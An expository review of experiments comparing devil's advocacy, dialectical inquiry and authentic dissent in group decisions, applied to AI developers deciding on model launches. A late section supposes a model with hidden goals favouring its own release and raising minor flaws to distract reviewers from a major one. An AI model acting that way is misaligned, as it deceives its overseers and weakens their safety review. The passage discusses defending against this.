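Getting a group to share more information does not always improve its decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had no help, and others had a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator increased the amount of information shared, mainly by drawing in the least engaged members, but neither human nor AI facilitation significantly changed the final choice. The experiment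 did not test devil's advocacy, but it suggests that a critic must both bring out facts and get the group to change its mind because of them.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each group had ten facts about each candidate. All three members knew four of them, and each member also knew two that the others didn't. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, an AI model that didn't know the right answer followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast.

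Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. When the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same when it wrote to members privately. Each version made the odds of a correct choice 2.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), which is a large improvement but a very uncertain estimate.

Devil's advocacy may explain only part of the improvement, because the same groups also received summaries and prompts. The study also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the AI made unanimous votes much more likely. Some of the improvement could therefore come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third switched to it. That would be useful, but it is different from finding an answer the group would have missed.

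The AI's devil's advocate messages also presented an alternative candidate, so they were closer to a counterplan than to pure criticism. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 24 groups, each of three "seniors" and one "junior". One condition used AI counterarguments on their own. These improved the atmosphere and participants' satisfaction, but the study did not measure the quality of the groups' decisions.

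Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the hiring task with the summaries and prompts switched off. Some groups would receive messages that only criticise the favourite, and others messages that also make the case for another candidate. Also counting each group's votes by majority would show whether the AI had helped groups find the right candidate or mainly helped them agree.

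## Is one procedure better than the other?

Neither procedure is reliably better. Devil's advocacy has tended to do better when people read arguments and decide alone. When groups argue in person, the results are closer, and which procedure does better varies between experiments. Researchers spent years disputing which kind of experiment was a fair test.

### Predictions made alone

The results least favourable to dialectical inquiry came from Richard Cosier and colleagues, who replaced the live argument with written reports. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes the design of one such study, Schwenk and Cosier (1980), *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*. Ninety-six business students had to predict price/earnings ratios (the price of a share divided by the profit per share)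 from three figures, which measured a company's ability to pay its bills, how fast it sold its inventory, and its debt. Some students read an expert's plan, some read the plan and a critique of it, and others read the plan and a counterplan.

In tasks of this kind, the experimenter decides how the right answer depends on the figures. A simple version is

Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + e

where Y is the number to predict, the Xs are the three figures, the bs are their weights and e is random error. Participants see the Xs and have to judge the weights. The experimenter can make the task harder by adding more error, which lowers R², the share of the variation in Y that the figures explain. If R² is 0.6, even someone who knew the exact weights would leave 40% of the variation unexplained. The great advantage of the design is that nobody has to judge the quality of an answer, because a good prediction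 is simply one close to Y.

Chanin and Shapiro (1982) reviewed these studies in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* and concluded that dialectical inquiry had done worse than devil's advocacy, or at best equally well. Schwenk and Cosier thought that two contradictory plans encourage a reader to choose between them, whereas a critique encourages the reader to examine the expert's assumptions and go back to the data.

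A simpler reason may be that readers split the difference between the two plans' predictions. Suppose the right answer is 15, the expert's plan leads to a prediction of 14, and the counterplan leads to 8. A reader who splits the difference will say 11, which is off by four instead of one. If the expert's plan had led to 8 and the counterplan to 14, the same habit would have reduced the error from seven to four. A critique has no such effect because it doesn't give the reader a second number. The result for dialectical inquiry therefore depends partly on how good a counterplan the experimenter writes.

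Another problem is that the order in which people read the reports may affect their predictions, and Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of this. In the example, a reader who gives more weight to the last report would end up nearer 8 if the counterplan came second and nearer 14 if it came first. An experimenter could then make dialectical inquiry look better or worse just by changing the order. Giving half the participants each order would cancel the effect, and a company could do the same when it sends executives two opposed memos.

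Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) also used tasks closer to running a business in the two studies reported in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*. In the first, 84 MBA students made predictions with the help of advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions more accurate. In the second, 108 undergraduates managed a simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, most of them received written advice in one of the three forms, and a control group received none. Students who read a critique earned more than those who read a counterplan or the expert's plan alone in all three simulated markets, and more than the control group in two of them.

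Cosier, however, found no significant difference overall when comparing the two procedures across three decision contexts in 1980. In 1982 Schwenk repeated the prediction task and added a fourth condition, in which students read the plan, a critique and a counterplan. These students did better than those who read only a plan and counterplan, as did students who read a plan and critique. Simko reports an objection from Chanin and Shapiro that seems right. They argued that dialectical inquiry was already supposed to include criticism, so Schwenk's fourth condition was closer to the real procedure than the one he called dialectical inquiry. The prediction experiments show that a second plan is a poor substitute for criticism, but they provide much less evidence about a debate in which each side criticises the other's plan.

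### Is a prediction a fair test?

Ian Mitroff and Richard Mason thought the prediction tasks left out most of the purpose of dialectical inquiry. Mitroff called it "above all, a learning process", in which people with a stake in the decision discover new options by arguing about it. The prediction tasks have no new options to discover, because the experimenter has already chosen the question, the relevant figures and the right answer. The participants also have no stake in the result and nobody to argue with.

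Cosier replied that strategic planning needed more controlled studies, and asked where medicine would be if doctors dismissed all research that did not involve real subjects in real settings. This is a good argument for experiments, but a drug trial has to use the drug that doctors intend to prescribe, and giving one person two reports to read is more like testing one of its ingredients.

Chanin (1983) criticised both sides in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*. Cosier and colleagues had studied individuals, left out the debate, and applied a method for ill-structured problems to a well-structured one. Mitroff and colleagues had studied real groups but never compared dialectical inquiry with anything else.

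Mitroff suggested that dialectical inquiry might be best for finding radically new alternatives, and experiments for choosing among them once the list was reasonably complete. Experiments can also test the first half of that suggestion, because researchers can count the alternatives that groups consider. When Valacich and Schwenk did this, groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives than groups using dialectical inquiry. This is only one experiment, and a count doesn't measure how original the alternatives were. The result is still some evidence against Mitroff's suggestion, because the groups were working on a case problem and finding alternatives was supposed to be dialectical inquiry's main strength.

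The dispute matters to AI developers because their decisions include both kinds of problem. They have to predict, for example, whether skilled attackers will get past a model's filters within a month, and they can eventually check that prediction against what happens. They also have to choose whether to offer the model to everyone, to software maintainers first or to nobody yet, and someone has to think of those options. Cosier's results are a better guide to such predictions than to such choices.

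### Combining the experiments

Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. It usually converts each result to an effect size, such as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so that profits, ratings and prediction errors are on one scale. Schwenk (1989) tried to resolve the dispute this way in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko, Schwenk found neither procedure superior.

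A second meta-analysis by Schwenk, in 1990, compared both procedures with the expert approach. Devil's advocacy led to better performance than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so on ill-structured tasks, the kind its inventors designed it for. Yet neither procedure was better than the other.

These findings look contradictory, but they can easily all be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that devil's advocacy improves on the expert approach by 0.30 standard deviations and dialectical inquiry by 0.15, and that each comparison has a margin of error of 0.20:

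| Comparison | Estimated difference | Plausible range | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy over the expert approach | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Yes |
| Dialectical inquiry over the expert approach | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | No |
| Devil's advocacy over dialectical inquiry | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | No |

On these numbers, devil's advocacy would probably be somewhat better, but the data could not rule out a tie. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence that the two procedures are equally good.

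Most of the individual experiments are far too small to detect a difference between the procedures reliably. An experiment needs about 64 groups for each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference of half a standard deviation. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups in total.

An average can also hide a difference between settings. If devil's advocacy is better for people who read alone and dialectical inquiry is better for people who debate, combining the two kinds of experiment could produce an average difference near zero, which would be wrong for both settings. Anyone applying the result to a company would need to know which kind of experiment is more like the company's meetings.

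### Why the field cases look better for dialectical inquiry

In a 2019 review of 52 studies, Fjermestad found that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Results also depended on whether people took part actively or passively. He noted that managers led the process in the field, while the experiments lacked leadership.

The experiments compare dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy, while the field studies mostly report that dialectical inquiry helped, without trying any other method on the same problem. Their findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Simko's review covers several field studies besides Mason's at RMK Abrasives, including one at a metals company and one on personnel decisions at a university. These studies generally concluded that dialectical inquiry helped managers structure ill-defined problems, but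 devil's advocacy might have helped just as much.

The choice of companies probably also made the procedure look better than it was. Mason and Mitroff wrote that their studies often began "at the point of disillusionment with traditional problem solving or planning technologies". Managers who have just given up on one method are likely to welcome almost any other, and a company at its worst moment will often improve whatever it does next. Selective reporting would add to this bias, because a consultant has little reason to publish an account of a debate that didn't help, and the client has even less reason to allow it. Nobody knows how many such failures there were, but the published cases probably went better than the typical one.

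Active participation also explains some of the difference. Dialectical inquiry did especially badly in a postal experiment by Cosier and Aplin, who sent a case to planners at the charity United Way of America. Planners who received two opposed reports wrote the plans with the most consistently low ratings. They were experienced and the problem was realistic, so inexperience cannot explain the result, but each of them worked alone. In face-to-face experiments by Schweiger and colleagues, where subgroups debated their plans, dialectical inquiry did at least as well as devil's advocacy. However, other group experiments favoured devil's advocacy, so debate seems to remove dialectical inquiry's disadvantage without reliably making it the better procedure.

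An executive who reads a plan and a counterplan the night before a launch meeting, and then votes, is doing roughly what Cosier's participants did. A company that cannot find time for the debate would probably do better to commission a critique than a counterplan.

Leadership is harder to test, but Chanin and Shapiro's own experiment comes closer to doing so than most. In it, 200 students in 51 teams ran simulated companies for 12 quarters, making one set of decisions a week. Each team had a president and three vice-presidents. In the dialectical version, the vice-presidents wrote three conflicting plans from the same data, debated them for up to 24 minutes, and agreed on the assumptions for a final plan. Other teams used devil's advocacy, and control teams organised themselves as they liked.

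The teams using dialectical inquiry sold more than those using devil's advocacy (635,000 units against 599,000) and had lower costs per unit ($27.64 against $28.80). The difference was not significant on other measures, and the researchers called the overall comparison inconsistent. Dialectical inquiry therefore had at most a modest advantage, even with a leader, an active debate and weeks of practice. But the leaders were students whose teams could replace them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the procedures work under a chief executive who can fire the critic.

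The figures are also less reliable than they would be from 51 independent teams. Chanin and Shapiro assigned two whole classes to each method, so a more able class or a more enthusiastic teacher could account for part of the difference. Companies in the game also compete for the same customers, so one team's success may lower another's results.

Researchers have tended to get results that favour the method they prefer. Cosier's group preferred devil's advocacy and usually found it better, Mason and Mitroff reported successes with the procedure they had developed, and Chanin's experiments favoured a dialectical method that Chanin had helped to design. In the 1983 experiment, Chanin compared that method with the nominal group technique, in which members write down ideas separately, discuss them in turn and vote. All six dialectical teams ranked above all six nominal group teams, but a different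 class used each method, so differences between the classes could explain the result. Researchers may prefer a method because it worked for them, but a comparison by people with no favourite would be more convincing than another by any of these researchers.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Most participants in these experiments were students, who know little about the business they are discussing. A developer's security staff could write a much better critique of a launch plan than students could, and the gap would probably be wider for a counterplan, which takes more knowledge to write. Experiments with students are therefore likely to understate what both procedures can do, especially dialectical inquiry. But experts have often defended their views in public, so they may be harder to persuade than students.

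Simko tried to find out whether students behave like managers by running the same business game with undergraduates, MBA students and 28 managers. The study compared dialectical inquiry, a variant of it, free discussion and a control condition, but not devil's advocacy. Simko made 42 predictions about differences between these approaches. The data confirmed 14 of them for the MBA students and 22 for the managers. With those totals, the two groups' results would be expected to match on about 21 predictions by chance, and they matched on 24. The results are too noisy to show whether students are a good substitute for managers. The study by Schweiger and colleagues, in which middle managers did equally well with either procedure, is more useful for this purpose.

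Participants in case experiments also receive all their information in one package, a limitation that Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged. A critic at an AI developer who doubts the filters can ask for another test. This again suggests that the experiments understate the value of organised dissent, provided that the critic objects early enough for the company to run the test.

The absence of a boss probably has the opposite effect. Students in a group of four don't risk a promotion by attacking the plan. Simko warned that if there is even a hint that top management finds a plan acceptable, an attempt to negate it may meet with "a less than enthusiastic debate". When a chief executive has already promised investors a launch date, both procedures are likely to help less than they did in the laboratory. But a boss's presence also inhibits free discussion, perhaps more, because people who object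 without being asked take a greater personal risk. So the experiments may overstate how good the final decision will be but understate how much the procedures improve on an ordinary meeting. A developer could reduce the boss's influence by having the critique or counterplan written before the chief executive gives an opinion.

Single-session experiments can't show the effects of practice or boredom. Practice helped the middle managers studied by Schweiger and colleagues under all three approaches, so single-session experiments may understate the quality of decisions without distorting the comparison. Simko's undergraduates worked together for about 14 weeks, and by the end they reported no significant difference between the approaches in how critically their groups had examined assumptions. MBA students and managers who met for only a day did report more critical examination under dialectical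 inquiry than in free discussion. The effect may wear off as a team gets used to the procedure. The undergraduates may also have answered the questionnaire less frankly because their course grades were at stake.

Judges' ratings probably overstate the benefits of both procedures, because judges reward thorough documents. Judges can also mark down caution that a developer wants. In the United Way experiment, they complained that plans based on two opposed reports showed an "excessive lack of risk-taking". That may be a fair criticism in a charity's planning case, but an executive deciding on an open-weight release, which no one can undo, might gladly accept a procedure that makes people more cautious. The same caution would be a drawback in a decision about a reversible trial with a few customers.

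Average ratings also don't show whether a procedure catches rare, disastrous flaws, which matters more for dangerous models than for ordinary products. If one launch plan in twenty contains such a flaw, a procedure could raise the average rating by improving the other nineteen and still miss the flaw every time. The prediction experiments have a similar weakness, because they reward being usually close over avoiding a rare catastrophe.

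Of the differences between the experiments and a real deployment decision, the low stakes are the most likely to make the laboratory results too optimistic. In Chanin's game, a student could earn at most one point individually for each decision and lost almost nothing by abandoning a favourite plan. Executives have far more to lose by accepting an objection, so they have more reason to find it unconvincing. High stakes should also make critics work harder. A developer's critics will therefore probably find more real problems than students do but have less chance of changing the decision with each one.

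A developer could test the two procedures on its own staff by planting a flaw in a realistic but fictitious safety report and giving the report to small teams that each use one procedure. It could then count how many teams find the flaw, and how many change the launch plan because of it, instead of relying on judges' ratings. If one procedure led to the right change 50% of the time and the other 70%, the developer would need about 90 teams per procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could spare that many people, but several developers could use the same report and combine their results.

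## Does the critic have to believe the objection?

It helps if colleagues think the critic believes the objection, and it seems to matter even more that nobody asked the critic to raise it. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both rely on assigned dissent, which is disagreement that someone voices because a role requires it. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted for years that assigned dissent could replace authentic dissent, which comes from a person who holds the view. In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic by having them say the same words.

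### The same argument from different critics

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes the first experiment. Four participants sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and all of them initially favoured less than $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, although the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups everyone appeared to agree, while in others one person appeared to argue for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

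Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and noted which side each supported. People who had faced authentic dissent generally had the most original thoughts, and they considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial position. An executive who hears an assigned critic attack a model's filters might likewise think of reasons the filters will hold, and leave the meeting more confident.

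The second experiment tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. In Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The critic was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments every time, and only the participants' information about the critic changed. They then suggested as many solutions as they could:

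| What participants knew of the critic's own view | Had the experimenter asked the critic to object? | Effect on participants' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the objection | No | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Agreed with the objection | Yes | No significant effect |
| Disagreed with the objection | Yes | No significant effect |
| Unknown | Yes | No significant effect |

The second row is surprising because participants knew that the critic believed the objection, yet the experimenter's request still removed the benefit. This suggests that if a developer knows one of its security researchers opposes a launch, appointing that researcher as official devil's advocate could make the objection less effective.

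The accomplice followed a script in every condition, so the experiment varied only whether participants thought the critic was sincere. A good actor could therefore have the same effect as a sincere critic. But a company that used one would be deceiving its own executives about a safety decision, and they would trust the next sincere critic less if they found out.

### Why an assigned objection carries less weight

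Nemeth argues that a role-player shows no courage or conviction. Colleagues cannot persuade a role-player to change position, so they treat the exchange differently from a real argument. By contrast, a person who persistently defends an unpopular view makes the others consider that they may be wrong.

Probability theory suggests another reason. A sincere objection is evidence in itself, because a competent colleague is more likely to object to a bad plan than to a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive sees a 30% chance that a launch plan has a serious flaw. A particular colleague would object to a flawed plan 60% of the time and to a sound plan 20% of the time. If the colleague objects, the chance of a serious flaw rises to

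(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 56%

An assigned critic objects whether or not the plan is flawed. That the critic objects therefore leaves the chance at 30%, and only the content of the objection can change the executive's mind. On this account, people are right to be less impressed by a devil's advocate.

But the account doesn't explain the second row of the table. Those participants knew that the critic sincerely disagreed, so the disagreement should have been as informative as one nobody had asked for. Perhaps they doubted the critic's sincerity, or stopped thinking about it once the role-play began. Otherwise the result fits Nemeth's explanation better.

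These were small laboratory experiments, each with one case and one script, so a different script might have given a different result. Finding no difference between the three kinds of devil's advocate is also weak evidence that they are equally ineffective. The researchers measured what individuals thought and suggested, and Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues warn in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that reading a dissenting opinion alone may have different effects from discussing it in a group.

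The scripted critic also could not respond to anything the participants wrote, and nobody had to answer the critic. In the full procedure, proposers revise their plan until the critics accept it. An executive who has to revise the plan can't simply collect reasons for leaving it alone, which probably helps explain why devil's advocacy can do better than free discussion in face-to-face experiments but did so badly here.

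### Groups that already disagree

In three further studies, researchers recorded people's real preferences before putting them into groups. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at whether groups sought information that supported their favourite option and avoided information against it. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

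The result is useful to AI developers because they choose much of their own evidence. Executives who all want to launch may ask for another test of attacks the filters already block. A colleague who wants to hold the model back is more likely to ask for a test the filters might fail.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured the decision itself in 2006, with 135 groups of three students who had to hire an airline pilot. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. This was another hidden profile. Each member knew three good and three bad points about the best candidate, but four good and only two bad about each of the others. Most people therefore arrived with the wrong favourite. The groups had no assigned critics, and their results depended heavily on what the members thought beforehand:

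| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

In a further 19 groups every member had all the facts, and all 19 chose correctly.

The second row shows that a dissenter can help even when wrong. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. They were therefore more likely to notice a candidate whom nobody had favoured. One group that agreed from the start exchanged no facts, because its members ended the discussion once they saw that they all favoured the same candidate.

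The improvement from 7% to 26% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and an earlier experiment found no such improvement. In 1985, Stasser and Titus reported success in 12% of groups that were meant to disagree and 24% of groups that were meant to agree. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of those 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences, so the older experiment was a poor test. The improvement from 26% to 62% is much clearer. Any disagreement may help, but a developer should care a great deal about whether its dissenter is likely to be right.

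The 2006 experiment can't show that an assigned critic would have done worse, because it didn't include one. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined how both genuine disagreement and devil's advocacy affect the tendency to continue with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Some groups agreed at the start and others did not, and some of each kind had a member who played devil's advocate. The tendency to escalate weakened in groups that both disagreed and used devil's advocacy.

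On this evidence, devil's advocacy works better as an addition to real disagreement than as a replacement for it. The role may help by giving a dissenting member an ally or by making it harder for the majority to close the discussion, but these explanations are guesses. The finding is most relevant to scaling decisions. A company that has spent heavily on a training run will be reluctant to stop it, and a formal critic may have little effect if everyone in the room wants to continue. Stopping is not always right, and the researchers discuss whether the groups that gave up sooner were rational.

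### Find a dissenter before appointing one

A developer should therefore look for someone who disagrees before it assigns anyone to argue the opposing side. Executives could each write down their preferred option and main reason before they discuss the launch, much as the participants in these experiments did. If one of them would prefer to give the flaw-finding model to software maintainers first, the chair can ask that person to argue for it as their own view. Nemeth's second experiment suggests not calling that person a devil's advocate.

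If all five executives agree, they can look for someone who disagrees further down the company or outside it. Varied backgrounds don't guarantee disagreement. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth gives the example of presidents who choose cabinets that are mixed by sex and race but share the president's ideology. A developer can make the same mistake by inviting an outside expert who has already praised the plan.

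The Catholic Church once invited a critic who believed the objection. Its procedure for making saints had included an official devil's advocate since 1587, but by Nemeth's account the Church abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it asked Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his case and decided that one of the main criticisms was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that the critique still improved the scrutiny of the evidence, although nobody can check what the Church would have done without it.

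A sincere critic can still be mistaken or have something to gain. A researcher who opposes a launch may want the same computers for another project. Executives can use the written reasons to see whether the objection concerns the evidence and whether the critic is well placed to judge it. Two dissenters with different reasons are better than one, partly because the group is then more likely to include someone who prefers the best option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend a wide spread of opinion for this reason, and because a lone dissenter is more likely to keep quiet.

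They also admit that a standing board can't change its members for every decision. An assigned critic is still worth having when nobody disagrees, provided the job involves real work. Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo against buying it, and answer questions about the memo. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. She gave no figures on whether the firm's investments improved, so this is only a promising idea. It does avoid one weakness of ordinary role-play, because the writers have to argue against their own decision.

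### AI models as critics

An AI model's critique is a very pure case of assigned dissent, because everyone knows the model was told to object. The model still has advantages as a devil's advocate, since it can write a critique in minutes and has no promotion to lose and no evident stake in the plan.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. The researchers asked 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate AI system, deliberately trained on biased data, gave each group a recommendation. GPT-3.5 argued against either this recommendation or the group's majority. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion.

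Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the recommendation and kept replying significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or about seven percentage points if groups were otherwise right 60% of the time. One barely significant result out of four could easily be luck. The gain also came mainly on cases like those in the system's training data, although the system's advice was worst on unfamiliar cases. Members of the groups that used this version rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, even though their decisions were the most accurate.

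Newer models have produced a larger improvement, but in groups that already disagreed. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, members began with evidence for different candidates. Like the participants in the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, they had reasons to disagree before they heard any objections from the AI. Córdova and colleagues suggest a harder test in which all members begin with the same wrong favourite. That would be closer to a launch meeting where all five executives already support the plan.

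The AI in the experiment also had none of the facts about the candidates. When it wrote to the whole group, members mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI. A model given the full safety report could do something different, such as pointing out that the testers tried the filters only against amateurs. The experiment did not test that ability, which may well be more valuable to an AI developer.

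### Do people listen to an AI critic?

People seem to respond to an AI's reasons more than to its opinion. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with people who had made moral decisions after seeing other views. Those who faced a human group described pressure and tension. Those who saw only an AI's opinion gave it little authority, and one said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI." People who also saw the AI's reasoning treated it as a guide, though they still felt the decision was their own. An AI critic that advised against a launch without giving reasons would probably have little influence.

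Lee and colleagues found a more serious problem when an AI model spoke for a person. In their experiment with senior and junior members, some juniors could privately send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The AI also posted objections it had generated itself, so the seniors could not tell which came from the junior. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer, but juniors rated how safely they could disagree at an average of 3.17 on a seven-point scale, against 4.25 in discussions without AI. They also felt more marginalised.

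The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior reported feeling intimidated after seeing the group ignore an opinion the AI had posted. A sincere objection seems to have had less effect here because seniors thought a machine had produced it, whereas in Nemeth's experiments a scripted objection had more effect because participants thought it was sincere. Only about a dozen juniors used this version, so the evidence is limited, but a developer should still be wary of using an AI model to pass on employees' safety concerns anonymously.

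The AI did better when it only raised its own objections. Some juniors then felt less alone, and a participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) made the same point. This could matter if it encouraged a real dissenter to speak. Nemeth argues that a majority draws its power from unanimity, so even a mistaken challenge can free others to disagree. But Lee and colleagues found no increase in the number of messages juniors sent, and across the experiment the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Another participant in the 2025 study thought an AI that did not change the outcome was not worth the effort.

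Companies could avoid some of this resistance by giving the AI's critique to a member of staff before the meeting. An engineer who checks an objection and finds it convincing can present it as a sincere opinion. The executives then hear authentic dissent from someone who understands the system and can answer their questions. An objection that convinces nobody may not deserve the executives' time, although the engineer should record why it was unconvincing.

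### When a model reviews its own release

Using several AI critics adds less protection than it seems to, because models that learned from similar data are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose that each of two AI reviewers misses 20 of every 100 serious flaws. If their mistakes were independent, only four flaws would get past both. If a shared blind spot accounts for half of each reviewer's misses, about 11 would. Adding more reviewers with that blind spot would not reduce the number below ten. A human specialist who misses more flaws overall might still be a better second reviewer, if the specialist's mistakes are different.

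Models may also agree too readily with one another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports this tendency in models standing in for human groups. A developer that simulated its safety board with AI models could see agreement that the real board would not reach. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each model gave a private answer in every round as well as the one it shared with the others. A company could help reveal false agreement among its AI reviewers by collecting both sets of answers and showing them to executives.

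Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. Telling a model to act as devil's advocate does not fully solve this, because the user now wants objections, and the model will produce them for good and bad plans alike. Before assigning the role, the company could ask for a recommendation without revealing which plan it prefers. It could also give the same report to two fresh copies of the model, telling one that the company wants to launch and the other that it wants to wait. If the two disagree about how strong the safety evidence is, they are probably responding to the company's wishes.

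The conflict of interest is sharpest when a model helps to assess its own release. The model may have a stake in the decision even though it has no reputation or salary to protect. As METR warned, a model may pursue goals that nobody intended, and those could include its own wider use. A harmless model would probably approve its own release, but so might a dangerous one with that goal, so approval is very weak evidence that a model is harmless.

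Staff can check a specific objection without trusting the model that raised it. For example, if the model points out that nobody tested requests split into smaller parts, staff can check whether that is true. Developers can therefore use a model to find problems with its own release while giving no weight to its reassurances. But a model with hidden goals could raise many minor flaws to distract reviewers from a major one, so the model should never be the only critic.

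Using other models avoids part of this conflict but has drawbacks. An older model from the same company is less likely to share a goal that the new one picked up in training, but it may miss subtler flaws. A competitor's model may miss different flaws, but using it could mean sending confidential test results to the competitor. An open-weight model run on the developer's own computers avoids that risk, although it may be less capable. The company also has an interest in the result, so it should settle the instructions before it sees any critique and send every critique to the decision-makers unedited.

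A developer could choose between these critics with the same planted-flaw test it might use on its staff. The test is much faster with AI models, because a model can review hundreds of fictitious reports in a day. The reports need to contain different flaws, since running one model many times on the same report mostly measures the model's consistency. The developer would still need human participants to learn whether a correct objection from an AI changes anyone's decision.

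## What does structured disagreement cost a team?

Structured disagreement can have four drawbacks for a team. It takes time, and members may dislike the process or feel little commitment to the resulting decision. They may also not want to work together again. Unlike an AI critic, a human critic has to keep working with the people whose plan they attacked.

These drawbacks can occur separately. An executive may hate a two-hour debate and still back the result, or enjoy the debate and then do little to carry out the decision. An AI developer should probably worry more about the second reaction. Restricting the flaw-finding model to software maintainers works only if, for months after the meeting, staff keep checking who has access.

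### What people reported after the experiments

After their study of price/earnings ratios, Schwenk and Cosier tested devil's advocacy in groups whose members agreed at the start and in groups whose members did not. This let them separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of existing disagreement. Devil's advocacy led to more critical evaluation, but members were less keen to work together again. Its effect on their commitment to the decision depended on whether they had agreed beforehand, so a developer cannot predict that effect from the procedure alone. If executives write down their preferences before the meeting, the chair will at least know whether they already agree.

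By contrast, participants in Chanin and Simko's business-game experiment liked dialectical inquiry better than consensus. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so wishful thinking doesn't easily explain the result. Nor does different wording, since they used the same questionnaire as the 1986 experiment in which consensus groups were the most satisfied. But their paper is inconsistent about devil's advocacy. According to the abstract, participants preferred dialectical inquiry to both other approaches, while according to the findings section, they preferred both conflict procedures to consensus. There were so few groups for each approach that one unusually satisfied group could have produced either pattern.

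Most of the other evidence suggests that structured disagreement has drawbacks for a team. Managers in the 1989 experiment accepted decisions less readily after structured conflict, and Fjermestad's remote groups were less willing to work together again after dialectical inquiry than after consensus. Satisfaction with the process also doesn't reliably predict satisfaction with the decision. Valacich and Schwenk's computer groups liked the process more than the face-to-face groups did, but they were no more satisfied with the decision.

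How long structured disagreement delays a launch depends largely on when the work starts. Suppose two engineers spend three days writing a critique and five executives spend two hours discussing it. That takes six days of staff time and ten executive hours, which is little for a decision about a frontier model. If the engineers start only when testing ends, the launch has to wait three days, plus however long the revisions take. If they start while the tests are still running, the critique may not delay the launch at all.

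### How an argument about a plan becomes personal

Researchers who study work teams usually measure task conflict (disagreement about the work) and relationship conflict (personal friction) by questionnaire. Typical questions are how often members disagree about the work, for task conflict, and how much anger there is in the group, for relationship conflict.

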